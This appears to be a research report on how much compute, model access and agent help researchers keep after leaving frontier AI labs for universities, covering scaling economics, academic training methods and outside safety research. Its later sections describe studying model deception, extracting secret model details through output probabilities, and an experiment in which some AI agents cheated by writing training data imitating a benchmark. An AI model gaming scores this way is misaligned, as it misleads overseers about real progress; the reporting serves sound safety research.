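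Since Claude models did both the investigating and the rating, their errors could push the 26% in either direction. A large share of AI-led tasks also may not speed up research proportionally. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic considered its research significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast. In an earlier survey, Anthropic staff put their own gain at about fourfold, an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely too high.

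### How far ahead unreleased models are

A university can buy access to public models, but lab staff can work with newer ones. No lab regularly publishes the size of this lead, so outsiders infer it from dates. In July 2026, the month GPT-5.6 launched, OpenAI's researchers were already running reinforcement learning experiments on the next generation, called Astra. By October, the news agency AFP had reported that an engineer used GPT-6 Astra to decode an old cipher. These dates suggest a lead of perhaps two or three months. The practical advantage could be shorter, because a model still in training may not help much with research.

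Agents are improving so quickly that being even a few months behind is a nuisance for a researcher, though hardly a reason to give up research. Agents' success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled between March and October. If better models caused all of that improvement, a researcher whose agents were three months behind would have seen them complete about 34% of such tasks in October instead of 46%.

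A classified project could make the lag much longer, because a government that kept its best system secret would set no release date. University researchers would then depend on whatever public or open-weight models remained available.

### Whether agents can make up for missing compute

Agents could also help researchers who leave. With a modest AI budget, one professor can write and debug code that used to require several engineers. At OpenAI, attendance fell in 2026 at the office hours where teams helped researchers with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them. Researchers without an engineering team stand to gain more from agents than those who already had one, so agents may well reduce the loss of engineering support, though it is less clear that they can reduce the loss of chips.

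Economists approach this question through the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute, usually written σ, which measures how strongly the mix of the two responds to a change in their relative price. If σ is above 1, extra labour can replace much of the missing compute, for instance because researchers can design and choose experiments more carefully. If σ is below 1, extra labour soon stops helping, because new ideas still need tests that researchers lack the compute to run.

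Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese lab DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their first model fits the equation

ln(research compute ÷ staff) = σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute) + constant

and gives a σ of 2.58. Over the decade compute became far cheaper relative to wages, and labs bought so much more of it that its share of their spending rose. Firms behave this way when one input can easily replace another.

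The second model counts experiments instead of FLOP. As frontier models grow, a test at or near frontier scale takes more compute, so Whitfill and Wu divide research compute by the compute used for training. They estimate a σ of −0.10. The theory rules out negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

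The two results conflict because FLOP became cheaper while frontier experiments became more expensive. Each experiment needed so many more FLOP that its cost rose faster than wages. Labs still spent a growing share of their money on compute, which looks like substituting compute for researchers if the price is measured per FLOP, but looks like a need for experiments that labs couldn't do without if it is measured per experiment.

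The data are too weak to settle which model is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. That assumption keeps the number of frontier experiments constant, and they acknowledge that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. Denain and Wu's later figures imply that OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other research compute as on final runs, though part of the difference between the two ratios probably comes from what each source counts as training. The staff numbers also include people who do no research.

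Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. They suggest that labs ask their managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Other work has mostly avoided the problem. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) assumed a σ of 1, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) left experiment compute out of its model.

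The disagreement matters a great deal to someone deciding whether to leave. Suppose a researcher moves to a university with 1/55 of their former compute and the same agents as before. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, so that σ is 1. Keeping those weights and changing only σ gives very different results:

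| Value of σ | Research output, compared with staying | Labour needed to make up the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 (Whitfill and Wu's first model) | 42% | 2.5 times as much |
| 1 (Greenblatt's formula) | 16% | 27 times as much |
| 0 (close to Whitfill and Wu's second model) | 2% | no amount is enough |

The formulas describe whole labs, so these numbers are only illustrative for one person. Still, agents could plausibly close the gap only in the first case. They would have to make a researcher who left at least 2.5 times as productive as colleagues who stayed, and those colleagues also have agents, with newer models and much larger budgets. A small university group with agents can certainly do more than the same group could in 2024, but that doesn't mean it has gained on the labs.

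Events inside the labs also suggest that agents leave researchers wanting more compute. OpenAI calls compute a "gating factor" and expects it to matter more as other obstacles shrink. In August 2026 the company restricted work on Astra for security reasons, and within a week the number of chips assigned to Astra-class models in the workloads it tracked fell by 59%. Researchers quickly moved other models onto the freed chips, offsetting about 85% of the drop.

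METR attributed 80% of the past year's acceleration in research at Anthropic to AI. Tadepalli argues that the true share is below half, because faster researchers give a company a strong reason to buy more research compute, and the extra compute accounts for much of the gain.

How much a researcher loses depends partly on how small an experiment can be and still answer their question. Whitfill and Wu give the example of a result that carries over from a thousandth of frontier scale, which lets a lab run a thousand tests with the compute of one full-scale test. Someone whose small-scale results carry over like this may never have needed 260 chips, and would lose less than the table suggests. The same is true for people doing much of safety research, which by Anthropic's account usually needs far less compute than training frontier models. A researcher who studies effects that appear only in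 very large training runs would lose nearly everything, even with very good agents.

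## Building and improving models on a university budget

Suppose a university gives one project 100 H100s for 30 days, about one and a half times the largest award Harvard offers its faculty. At 40% of peak speed, each chip does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, and 30 days is 2.6 million seconds:

100 chips × (4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second) × (2.6 × 10⁶ seconds) ≈ 10²³ FLOP

DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study found that a given amount of training compute produces the best model at roughly 20 tokens per parameter. A model with N parameters therefore needs 20N tokens, and the rule of thumb for training compute gives 6 × N × 20N, or 120N², floating-point operations. With 10²³ operations, that works out to a model of about 30 billion parameters trained on about 600 billion tokens.

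That is a serious research model, but frontier models take far more compute. A cluster of 1,100 H100s, slightly larger than the Kempner Institute's, would need about seven years to perform 10²⁶ FLOP. The half of OpenAI's 2025 fleet used for research could in principle perform the same computation in a little over three days.

### How much compute Claude models take

The 10²⁶ figure matters because Kaplan wrote in a December 2026 post that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) quotes the post as saying that many took "considerably less". The totals include both pretraining and reinforcement learning. Vladimir Nesov pointed out in the same discussion that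 "most" means the largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have taken more.

These numbers are lower than outsiders had assumed, and low enough that public machines could perform some final training runs. Horizon, with about 10,000 H100-equivalents, could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in nine or ten months if nobody else used it. If a particular Claude model took only 10²⁵ FLOP, the 1,100-chip cluster could perform that much computation in about nine months.

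*Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, attributes much of the recent improvement to better algorithms and believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors. A university using published methods would therefore need more FLOP to reach the same capability. It would also need compute for the experiments that lead up to the final run. If those took nine times as much compute as the run itself, roughly the ratio at OpenAI in 2024, the 1,100-chip cluster would be busy for about seven years even with a 10²⁵ FLOP model.

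The disclosure is more encouraging for someone who invents methods. If better algorithms account for much of the progress, a good idea can contribute more than a large cluster. But McCandlish also calls compute an important foundation of AI research, and Anthropic presumably tested its ideas on far more chips than a university has.

### Models trained outside companies

Nonprofits and universities have trained several large language models from scratch. The table lists the best known, with an estimate of how long each final run would take on 1,100 H100s at the speed assumed above. The training compute for the three 2025 models comes from the rule of thumb.

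| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training FLOP | Time on 1,100 H100s | Who supplied the compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 32B (2025) | 32 billion | about 5.5 trillion | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 4 weeks | Allen Institute for AI |
| Marin 32B (2025) | 32 billion | 6.4 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 5 weeks | Google |
| Apertus 70B (2025) | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 5 to 6 months | Swiss National Supercomputing Centre |
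| Marin 535B-A23B (2026) | 535 billion, 23 billion active per token | 18 trillion | 2.7 × 10²⁴ | 10 weeks | Jen-Hsun and Lori Huang Foundation |

Marin is an open project that began at Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models and now belongs to the nonprofit Open Athena. It publishes its code, data, training curves and failed experiments as the work proceeds. Google donated the compute for Marin's 32-billion-parameter model through its TPU Research Cloud, which provides access to Google's own AI chips, called TPUs (Marin model card). According to Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025), one researcher kept the run going all summer while working mostly on other Marin projects, even though Google could reclaim some of the chips at any time. A small team can evidently manage a run of this size with donated hardware and mature software.

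The 535-billion-parameter model is a mixture of experts, a network divided into many parts that uses only a few of them for each token. 虎嗅网's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026) reports that training ran on 11 Nvidia systems with 72 GB200 chips each. Those 792 chips equal about 2,000 H100s, twice the Kempner cluster. A gift from the foundation of Nvidia's chief executive and his wife provided the compute, according to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026). Pretraining finished on 5 November after about 11 weeks, according to Dial's *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (2026). At that pace, the chips did only about half as much useful work as the opening calculation assumes, so seven years for 10²⁶ FLOP may be optimistic for models of this type.

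Even this run used less than 3% of 10²⁶ FLOP. The model still had to go through post-training, the stages that turn a text predictor into a useful assistant, so it can't yet be compared with finished products, but Snowball, a smaller Marin model, can. Snowball has 67 billion parameters, 2 billion of them active per token. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) puts it 9 to 15 months behind the best open-weight models of similar size. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that the best open-weight models of any size trail closed ones by about four months. Snowball is therefore at least a year behind the frontier, and probably more, because the best open-weight models are much larger.

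Two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, built Apertus with the national supercomputing centre. They wanted a model that industry and public administration could trust, so they respected data licences and included local European languages. They did not design it to compete with frontier labs, according to Schneier on Security's *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"* (2026). The Allen Institute for AI, a Seattle nonprofit, builds OLMo mainly so that researchers can study how a language model develops. OLMo 3 took 8.34 million GPU-hours, enough to keep 1,100 GPUs busy for more than ten months.

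These models are scientifically useful because they come with their data. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the training data information that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. A researcher studying how a certain kind of text affects a model needs something like OLMo or Marin. But none of these projects has built a frontier model, and each depended on a large institution or donor. Google and the family of Nvidia's chief executive provided the compute for Marin's two models in the table. Google competes at the frontier itself, and Nvidia's customers include frontier labs. A researcher who left for academia could not count on similar gifts if a classified project were absorbing most of the country's chips.

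### Three methods found on small budgets

Universities have done better at supplying methods. FlashAttention, direct preference optimisation and Muon all began with experiments on a handful of GPUs, and large developers adopted each within about two years.

Tri Dao, then a doctoral student at Stanford, published FlashAttention with four colleagues in 2022. It speeds up attention, the step in which a transformer compares every token in a text with the others. Nearly all current language models are transformers. For 8,000 tokens, attention can require a table of 64 million scores, which the network computes many times over. Standard programs wrote this table to the GPU's main memory and read it back, which took longer than the arithmetic. FlashAttention processes the table in blocks small enough for the chip's fast internal memory and keeps running totals, so it never stores the whole table.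 The result is the same apart from rounding. On A100 GPUs, the team trained the small language model GPT-2 up to three times as fast as with a popular existing program.

PyTorch, the software that most AI researchers use, added FlashAttention the following year. Dao later became a professor at Princeton and chief scientist of the cloud company Together AI.

**Direct preference optimisation (DPO).** Developers often improve a model by showing people two answers and asking which is better. The usual procedure trained a second model to predict these preferences, and then used reinforcement learning to make the first model score well. In 2023 Rafael Rafailov, Archit Sharma, Eric Mitchell and three Stanford professors showed that a single formula could replace both steps. For a preferred answer A and a rejected answer B, training minimises

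loss = −log S(β × [gain(A) − gain(B)])

Here gain(A) is the logarithm of how many times more likely the model has become to give answer A since training began, and gain(B) is the same for answer B. S maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β controls how strongly the formula keeps the model close to its original behaviour. The loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one, so ordinary training is enough.

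The largest model in the Stanford experiments had about 6 billion parameters. The team released code that could train a 2.8-billion-parameter model on four A100s in under three hours. Meta used DPO the next year for its Llama 3 models, including one with 405 billion parameters. OpenAI, where Mitchell went to work, added DPO to the service that lets customers adapt its models.

**Muon** is an optimiser, the rule that turns each measured error into a change in the model's weights. The standard optimiser, Adam, scales the change to each weight separately. Muon treats a whole matrix of weights together and evens out the strength of the change in different directions, so that a few directions do not dominate. Keller Jordan developed it with several collaborators in 2024, during an open online contest to train a 124-million-parameter model as quickly as possible on eight H100s. Some of the mathematics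 came from researchers at MIT.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI reported in 2025 that the Muon optimiser needed about half as much compute as Adam for the same result. To use Muon on larger models, Moonshot had to rescale the updates and add a term that keeps the weights small. In Kimi K2, its trillion-parameter model, some attention scores grew so large that it had to add another correction. Dial lists Muon as the base optimiser for Marin's largest model. Jordan, who developed Muon, joined OpenAI.

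Meta and Moonshot published what they did, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind rarely describe how they train their models, so it is harder to confirm whether they have adopted these methods. The three methods are also hand-picked successes, so we can't tell from them how many academic ideas failed or went unnoticed. Still, they show that a researcher doesn't need a frontier cluster to find something large developers want. In each case one server was enough to show an advantage, and the inventors released code that others could try the same day.

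Several of the people involved then left for companies, and people connected to Marin are now doing the same. Sanmi Koyejo, the Stanford adviser of a doctoral student who developed Marin 32B, joined Meta in July 2026, as 张 reported in *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*.

### Gains that grow with compute

Such successes may not continue, mainly because some methods help large models much more than small ones. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI and MIT estimated that better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) investigates which methods were responsible.

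The MIT team measured compute-equivalent gain. If an old method needs five times as much compute as a new one to reach the same performance, the new method has a gain of five. Earlier researchers generally treated this number as fixed, but the MIT team let it vary with the size of the training run.

The researchers first took a small modern transformer and swapped out its components one at a time, including the optimiser, the way it encodes word order, and the normalisation steps that keep its internal numbers in a workable range. Most of these components gave a gain of less than 2x. All the tested changes together, including the move from LSTMs, an older type of network, to transformers, gave a gain of 7.9x. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7x, so the improvements partly overlap. Adding published estimates for better data, tokenisers and mixtures of experts brought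 the total to about 76x, still far below 22,000x.

The team then trained transformers and LSTMs of various sizes, all below 30 million parameters. The transformer's advantage grew with compute. To reach a modest level of performance, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer, but to reach a better level it needed 29 times as much. Extending these trends to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a notable model in 2023, they got

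352 (LSTM to early transformer) × 3.7 (better balance of parameters and data) × 2.6 (other changes) ≈ 3,400

At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain could be as low as 20. A frontier lab would get far more out of the same papers than a small laboratory would.

Cunningham and colleagues overstate the evidence that progress has favoured large scales when they call it conclusive. At 20 tokens per parameter, the largest transformer in the study would take about 10¹⁷ FLOP to train, so the 2023 figure relies on extrapolating the trend to more than 100,000 times that compute. Gundlach and colleagues found that their broad conclusion survived a 25% change in the difference between the two slopes, but they acknowledge that better-tuned LSTMs might have narrowed the gap. They also left out reinforcement learning and ran no tests of data themselves. FlashAttention does not count as a gain on their measure, because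 it saves time without reducing the number of operations.

A university group comparing the two networks at the smallest scale would still have found the transformer several times better and chosen the right design, though it would have underestimated its value. The changes made to the transformer since 2017 had nearly the same effect at every size tested, so small experiments could measure them properly.

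The main danger is that a method can look useless on a small model but become valuable on a large one. Gundlach and colleagues raise this possibility without giving a confirmed case. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates it with invented numbers in which a mixture of experts might save 10% of the compute at 10²⁰ FLOP but give a fourfold gain at 10²⁵. A researcher with a small budget could reasonably drop such a method, and a frontier lab that retested it at a larger size would get the credit.

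The 100-chip project from the start of this calculation has 10²³ FLOP, which is much more than the MIT experiments used and enough for seven runs of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP each. A university could therefore check some of the trends that Gundlach and colleagues had to extrapolate, although LSTMs use GPUs inefficiently and would take longer to train than the FLOP count suggests.

### Whether scale matters less than it did

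Sara Hooker, who formerly led the research arm of the AI company Cohere, thinks the advantage of large budgets is shrinking. *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) examines whether bigger models are always better, and *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (Hooker, 2025) develops the answer. Small models now routinely beat much larger, older ones. For example, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters outperforms Falcon with 180 billion, and Aya 23 with 8 billion outperforms BLOOM with 176 billion. Hooker attributes much of recent progress to techniques that add little training compute, such as training on instructions, learning from a stronger model's answers, and letting a model reason in steps before replying.

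Hooker also says the belief in scaling has "marginalized academia from meaningfully participating in AI progress" (quoted in Dubach, *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*). She expects computer scientists' ideas to matter more again if compute brings less reliable gains.

The comparisons between models are correct, but they are based on parameter counts, and a small model can take a lot of compute to train. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, which took 7 × 10²³ FLOP. That is a fifth of the compute used for Falcon but nearly twice that used for BLOOM, and it would take the 100-chip project seven months. Some of the techniques that need little compute also depend on a stronger model's answers, and someone else had to use a lot of compute to train that model.

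The relation between compute and pretraining loss is better evidence of diminishing returns. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* defines accuracy as one divided by the loss, and notes that accuracy rises with about the twentieth root of compute. A thousand times as much compute then improves accuracy by only 41%. In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Neil Thompson uses similar reasoning to argue that the performance gap between large and small budgets grows for a time and then shrinks as computing gets cheaper. Thompson also supervised the MIT study of scale-dependent methods, so evidently returns can diminish while the largest developers continue to get the most from new methods.

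Small differences in loss can still matter a lot in practice, and loss doesn't measure much of what post-training adds. Radar Digital, using Kaplan's figures, reports that Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 had nearly identical pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. OpenAI's o3 scored 149 on the same index, 12 points more than GPT-4.5, although GPT-4.5 had lower loss. The companies measure loss on different data and the test settings varied, but the pattern supports Hooker's view that larger pretraining runs are only one way to improve a model.

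Universities can work on post-training without paying for pretraining by using open-weight models, but they face other shortages. Feuer found that open software for reinforcement learning was immature compared with what frontier labs use, and that very little good training data for it was public. Some newer companies get around this by buying private data and employing large engineering teams, which a professor would find hard to do even with plenty of GPUs.

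### Using small runs to predict large ones

If researchers could predict the results of large training runs from small ones, cluster size would matter much less. Such predictions have a mixed record. In 2020, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI concluded that developers with more compute should increase model size much faster than training data. Developers trained several large models on too little text before the Chinchilla study contradicted this advice. Later researchers traced the error partly to the use of small models.

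Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) argue in *Small-Scale Experiments* that small models give misleading results mostly because researchers tune them badly. The team, from New York University and Meta, trained models of 4 to 34 million parameters, fitted a curve relating size and data to loss, and tested it on a model of 268 million. At each size they tried many combinations of settings, such as how much to adjust the model at each training step. They saw no pattern with 4 combinations, and 16 were still too few. They could see the curve with 64, but it didn't predict accurately until they used 256.

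Larger models are less sensitive to the choice of settings. About 8% of the combinations came close to the best result at 4 million parameters, compared with 28% at 134 million. A team that tries only a few settings on a small model may therefore reject a good idea because it happened to choose poor settings.

Academics have enough compute to tune models properly at the smallest size. A 4-million-parameter model trains in under an hour on one GPU, so 256 runs would take less than three days on the four GPUs a typical academic has. Lourie and colleagues used their procedure to compare two places to put the normalisation step in a transformer, a question that had taken the field years to settle, and got the same answer that developers had reached with large models. But they warn that small errors compound when researchers extend a curve too far. Their method also holds the training data fixed,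 so researchers can't use it to choose which data to train on.

Marin has tested loss predictions at larger sizes. Hall (2026) reports in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* that its Delphi series of models can predict the loss of runs 300 times larger to within 0.2%. For a later mixture-of-experts model trained with 10²³ FLOP, the team published its forecast in advance and was accurate to within 1%. A run 300 times larger than the 100-chip project's whole budget would use 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is within the range that Kaplan gives for most recent Claude models.

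Predicting the loss of one training recipe is easier than deciding which of two recipes is better, because the difference between them may be tiny. If loss is inversely proportional to the twentieth root of compute, reducing it by 1% takes about 22% more compute. A forecast with a 1% error could therefore miss a method that saves about a fifth of the training compute. An error of 0.2% corresponds to about 4% of compute, which is accurate enough for many decisions.

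Small runs can also reveal faults before a large run starts. The Marin team trained four smaller models, with 1.6 to 27.7 billion parameters, before starting the 535-billion-parameter model. These took about 1% of the main run's compute, or roughly eight days on 100 H100s. The team noticed that the weight changes were growing abnormally and added a penalty to prevent the main run from failing.

Some faults still appear only in the full run. Marin's account of its 32-billion-parameter model describes many more sudden jumps in loss than the team had seen with 8 billion parameters or in trials with 70 billion. The team eventually changed the network's design during the run. The larger trials had fewer jumps, so size alone can't explain the problem, and testing more small models first might not have predicted it.

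### Which questions a university can settle

A university can settle questions whose answer does not depend on the size of the model. One server is enough to prove that a program computes attention exactly and runs faster on a given chip. A university can also derive a mathematical result, such as the one behind DPO, or show that someone else's scaling law contains a mistake. It can measure modest, steady improvements to optimisers and network components if the researcher tunes every version properly and repeats the comparison over a wide range of model sizes. With 10²³ FLOP, that range now extends past the compute budget that Gundlach and colleagues assumed for a notable model in 2023.

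For other questions, a university can produce a promising result that somebody else has to confirm at a larger scale. Researchers could show that Muon was fast with eight GPUs, but they needed a trillion-parameter run to show that attention scores would grow out of control. A new type of network may outperform the transformer only at a size too large for any university to train. The best mixture of training data and the effect of long reinforcement learning may also change with scale.

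Researchers who leave frontier labs could therefore continue much of their work in academia if they study efficient GPU programs, optimisers or post-training formulas. Those who design new architectures would need a partner willing to test them at large scale. Moonshot ran such a test for the Muon optimiser and published the corrections Muon needed, so other academics could build on them. A classified project could run the same test but keep the corrections secret.

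## Safety research and scrutiny from outside the labs

University researchers who test finished models or study how to make them safer are more likely to lack access to the right model than to lack chips. A larger campus cluster would not change this, because the company that owns a model decides who may use it, how closely they may examine it and for how long.

### What each level of access makes possible

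Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, sort model access into three levels. Black-box access means sending prompts and reading the output. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internal numbers and some ability to retrain it, and white-box access gives a full view. A finer division shows more clearly which studies an academic can do:

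| Access | What the researcher can do | A study that needs it | Where an academic can get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Send text and read the answers | Counting how often a model deceives its users | Paid services, for released models |
| Output probabilities | See how likely the model was to choose each token | Measuring how likely a rare harmful answer is | Open-weight models, some paid services |
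| Fine-tuning | Train the model further on chosen examples | Checking whether safety training removed a dangerous skill or only hid it | Open-weight models, some paid services |
| Internals | Read and change the numbers inside the model as it works | Looking for signs that a model "knows" its answer is false | Open-weight models |
| Weights | Download the model and analyse or retrain it by any method | Inventing a new safety training method | Open-weight models |
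| Training data and checkpoints | See what the model learned from, and earlier versions of it | Tracing a behaviour back to particular texts | A few fully open models, such as OLMo and Marin |

Prompting is a poor way to find rare behaviour. If a model gives a dangerous answer to some question once in 10,000 tries, a tester needs about 30,000 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it. A tester with access to the model's output probabilities can instead write out a dangerous answer and multiply the probabilities of its tokens to calculate how likely the model is to give it. This takes a single pass through the model, but it covers only the wordings the tester has thought of.

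Companies have a commercial reason to withhold these probabilities. In 2024 a team led by Google DeepMind researchers used them to work out, for less than $20, how many numbers represent each token in two small OpenAI models, a design detail OpenAI had kept secret. OpenAI and Google then changed their services to make such attacks harder.

A model that refuses to assist with a cyberattack may lack the skill or may only have learned to refuse. Fine-tuning helps distinguish the two cases, because if a little retraining brings the skill back, the model already had it. With access to a model's internals, a researcher can also record its activations while it processes true and false statements, train a simple classifier to tell the two apart, and then apply the classifier to the model's own answers.

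Outside researchers cannot answer some questions about a model even if they can download its weights. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) lists data attribution, which traces a behaviour to training examples, and weight differencing, which compares versions of a model, among the methods that need a developer's own records. Most open-weight releases do not include those records.

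Frontier labs give outsiders much less than this. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), outside evaluators rarely if ever see a model's training data, its internals or even basic documentation of its training. They also get little time. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. That is enough time to run existing tests but hardly enough to design new ones. The Sonnet 4.5 evaluators included the UK government's AI Security Institute, and a professor would have much less leverage than the institute to ask for more.

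### How far open-weight models trail

Open-weight models allow every kind of study in the table except those that need training records. The drawback is that they are behind the best closed models, by an amount that depends on the test:

- **General capability:** Epoch AI, like Mozilla, put the average lag since January 2026 at four months. The difference was 8 points on its capability index, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.
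- **Cybersecurity:** Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months in October 2026. The UK institute had estimated four to seven months, as Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported in August.
- **Visual reasoning:** the lag was about seven months on a test that uses photographs of IKEA furniture assembly.
- **Private tests:** *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of 8 to 10 months on those with secret questions, against 4 to 6 months on public ones.

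Developers can tune a model to a public test, sometimes without meaning to, so the private tests are probably more reliable. All these figures compare released models, but lab staff seem to work with a new model two or three months before its release, so an academic using the best open-weight model is at least six months behind them.

For much safety research, differences in how developers trained their models matter more than a lag of this size. Many of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies such as Z.ai, Moonshot and Alibaba. These companies use their own data and safety training, so researchers who want to know whether Claude deceives its users have to test Claude itself.

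### Researcher programmes and restricted models

Labs subsidise outside research on their released models, but not generously. OpenAI offers up to $1,000 in credits, according to its *Researcher Access Program FAQ*. The maximum is less than half of what the company's own median researcher uses in a day. The credits are valid for 12 months on publicly available models, and OpenAI reviews applications once a quarter. Applicants need an affiliation with a university, nonprofit or other research organisation, and they lose the credits if they move to another one. OpenAI wants to support topics including alignment, interpretability (the study of how models work internally) and misuse.

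Anthropic gives free credits for safety and alignment research, but they don't cover unreleased or experimental models. It is more generous to other sciences. In August 2026 it offered up to $50,000 in credits per project through its AI for Science programme.

A few programmes go further. In December 2024 OpenAI invited safety researchers to apply for early access to unreleased models, including o3-mini. OpenAI's *Early Access Terms* (2024) limited them to safety research and let the company review their prompts and end their access. The safety fellowship that OpenAI launched in 2026 provides a stipend, mentoring and compute, but no access to internal systems.

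A company can give different users different levels of access to the same model. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that Mythos and the publicly available Claude Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Fable has safeguards that block or limit risky work in cybersecurity and biology. Only vetted organisations can use Mythos, through one programme for security teams and another for life scientists. Anthropic keeps these organisations' data for 30 days by default to monitor safety. Price is not the obstacle, since 10,000 prompts of 1,000 tokens each, with answers of the same length, would cost $480.

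A university group that studies deception could do most of its work with Fable, but a group that wants to measure how dangerous the model would be without safeguards needs Mythos and has to persuade Anthropic to admit it to one of the two programmes.

Shared services make large open-weight models easier to study. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), funded by the National Science Foundation, lets researchers read and change a model's internals over the internet. NDIF's *The Fabric* describes it as a Northeastern University project that works with the Delta computing cluster at the University of Illinois. The largest model listed in NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* is Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, its weights fill 810 gigabytes, more than ten H100s can hold, so a typical academic with four GPUs could not run it at full precision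 without such a service. But Meta released that model in July 2024, and it is far behind today's frontier. Neuronpedia, an open-source platform, also lets people explore and steer models' internals.

### Fixing faults in small models

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used AI agents to look for training methods that reduce ten known faults in open models with about 2 to 7 billion parameters. The faults included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and obedience to instructions hidden in a document.

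For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier research, proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one H200, and received a score from a separate program. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model. On each benchmark the score was

share of the gap closed = (new result − old result) ÷ (perfect result − old result)

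so a model that improved from 60% to 80% closed half the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of three to five such shares, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

For all ten faults, the top-scoring method improved results on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The methods Chen and colleagues selected for further tests also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 safety researchers proposed 30 methods for seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven. The comparison favoured the agents, because the researchers had up to eight hours each and could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score is the best of roughly 150 noisy attempts. Some agents cheated, for instance by writing training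 data that imitated a benchmark, and the team excluded the 2.4% of runs in which it detected cheating.

A university could easily afford this experiment. Each fault takes around 150 half-hour training runs, or 75 GPU-hours, so all ten need about 750 GPU-hours, which is less than 2% of Harvard's largest faculty award. Scoring the models takes more GPU time. Each agent cost about $4 an hour, so running five agents for 48 hours cost $960.

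The project was only partly academic, though. Chen and Kirchner work at Anthropic, Chen through its fellowship programme, and Wen is at the University of California, Berkeley. One part also required inside access, because the team had agents retrain an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 on about 2,400 examples. The retrained model scored close to the released one on the ten faults.

If agents can improve a benchmark score for $4 an hour, a researcher who leaves a lab to do the same thing by hand as a professor adds little. Chen and colleagues suggest that people should instead build the benchmarks and refine the methods that agents find. This human work may remain valuable because, as *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues, much alignment research involves vague tasks that are hard to check, so agents could produce convincing results with errors that nobody notices. Chen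 and colleagues chose faults that existing benchmarks could measure. Devising a trustworthy test for a fault that no benchmark covers is harder, but it requires very little hardware.

### Reading neurons in open models

Interpretability researchers can also do a lot with open weights. A neuron is a unit in a network that combines its inputs into one number. Many neurons seem to respond to unrelated things, and the leading explanation has been superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons uses each neuron to represent several concepts. Researchers therefore often train a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder, to separate the concepts.

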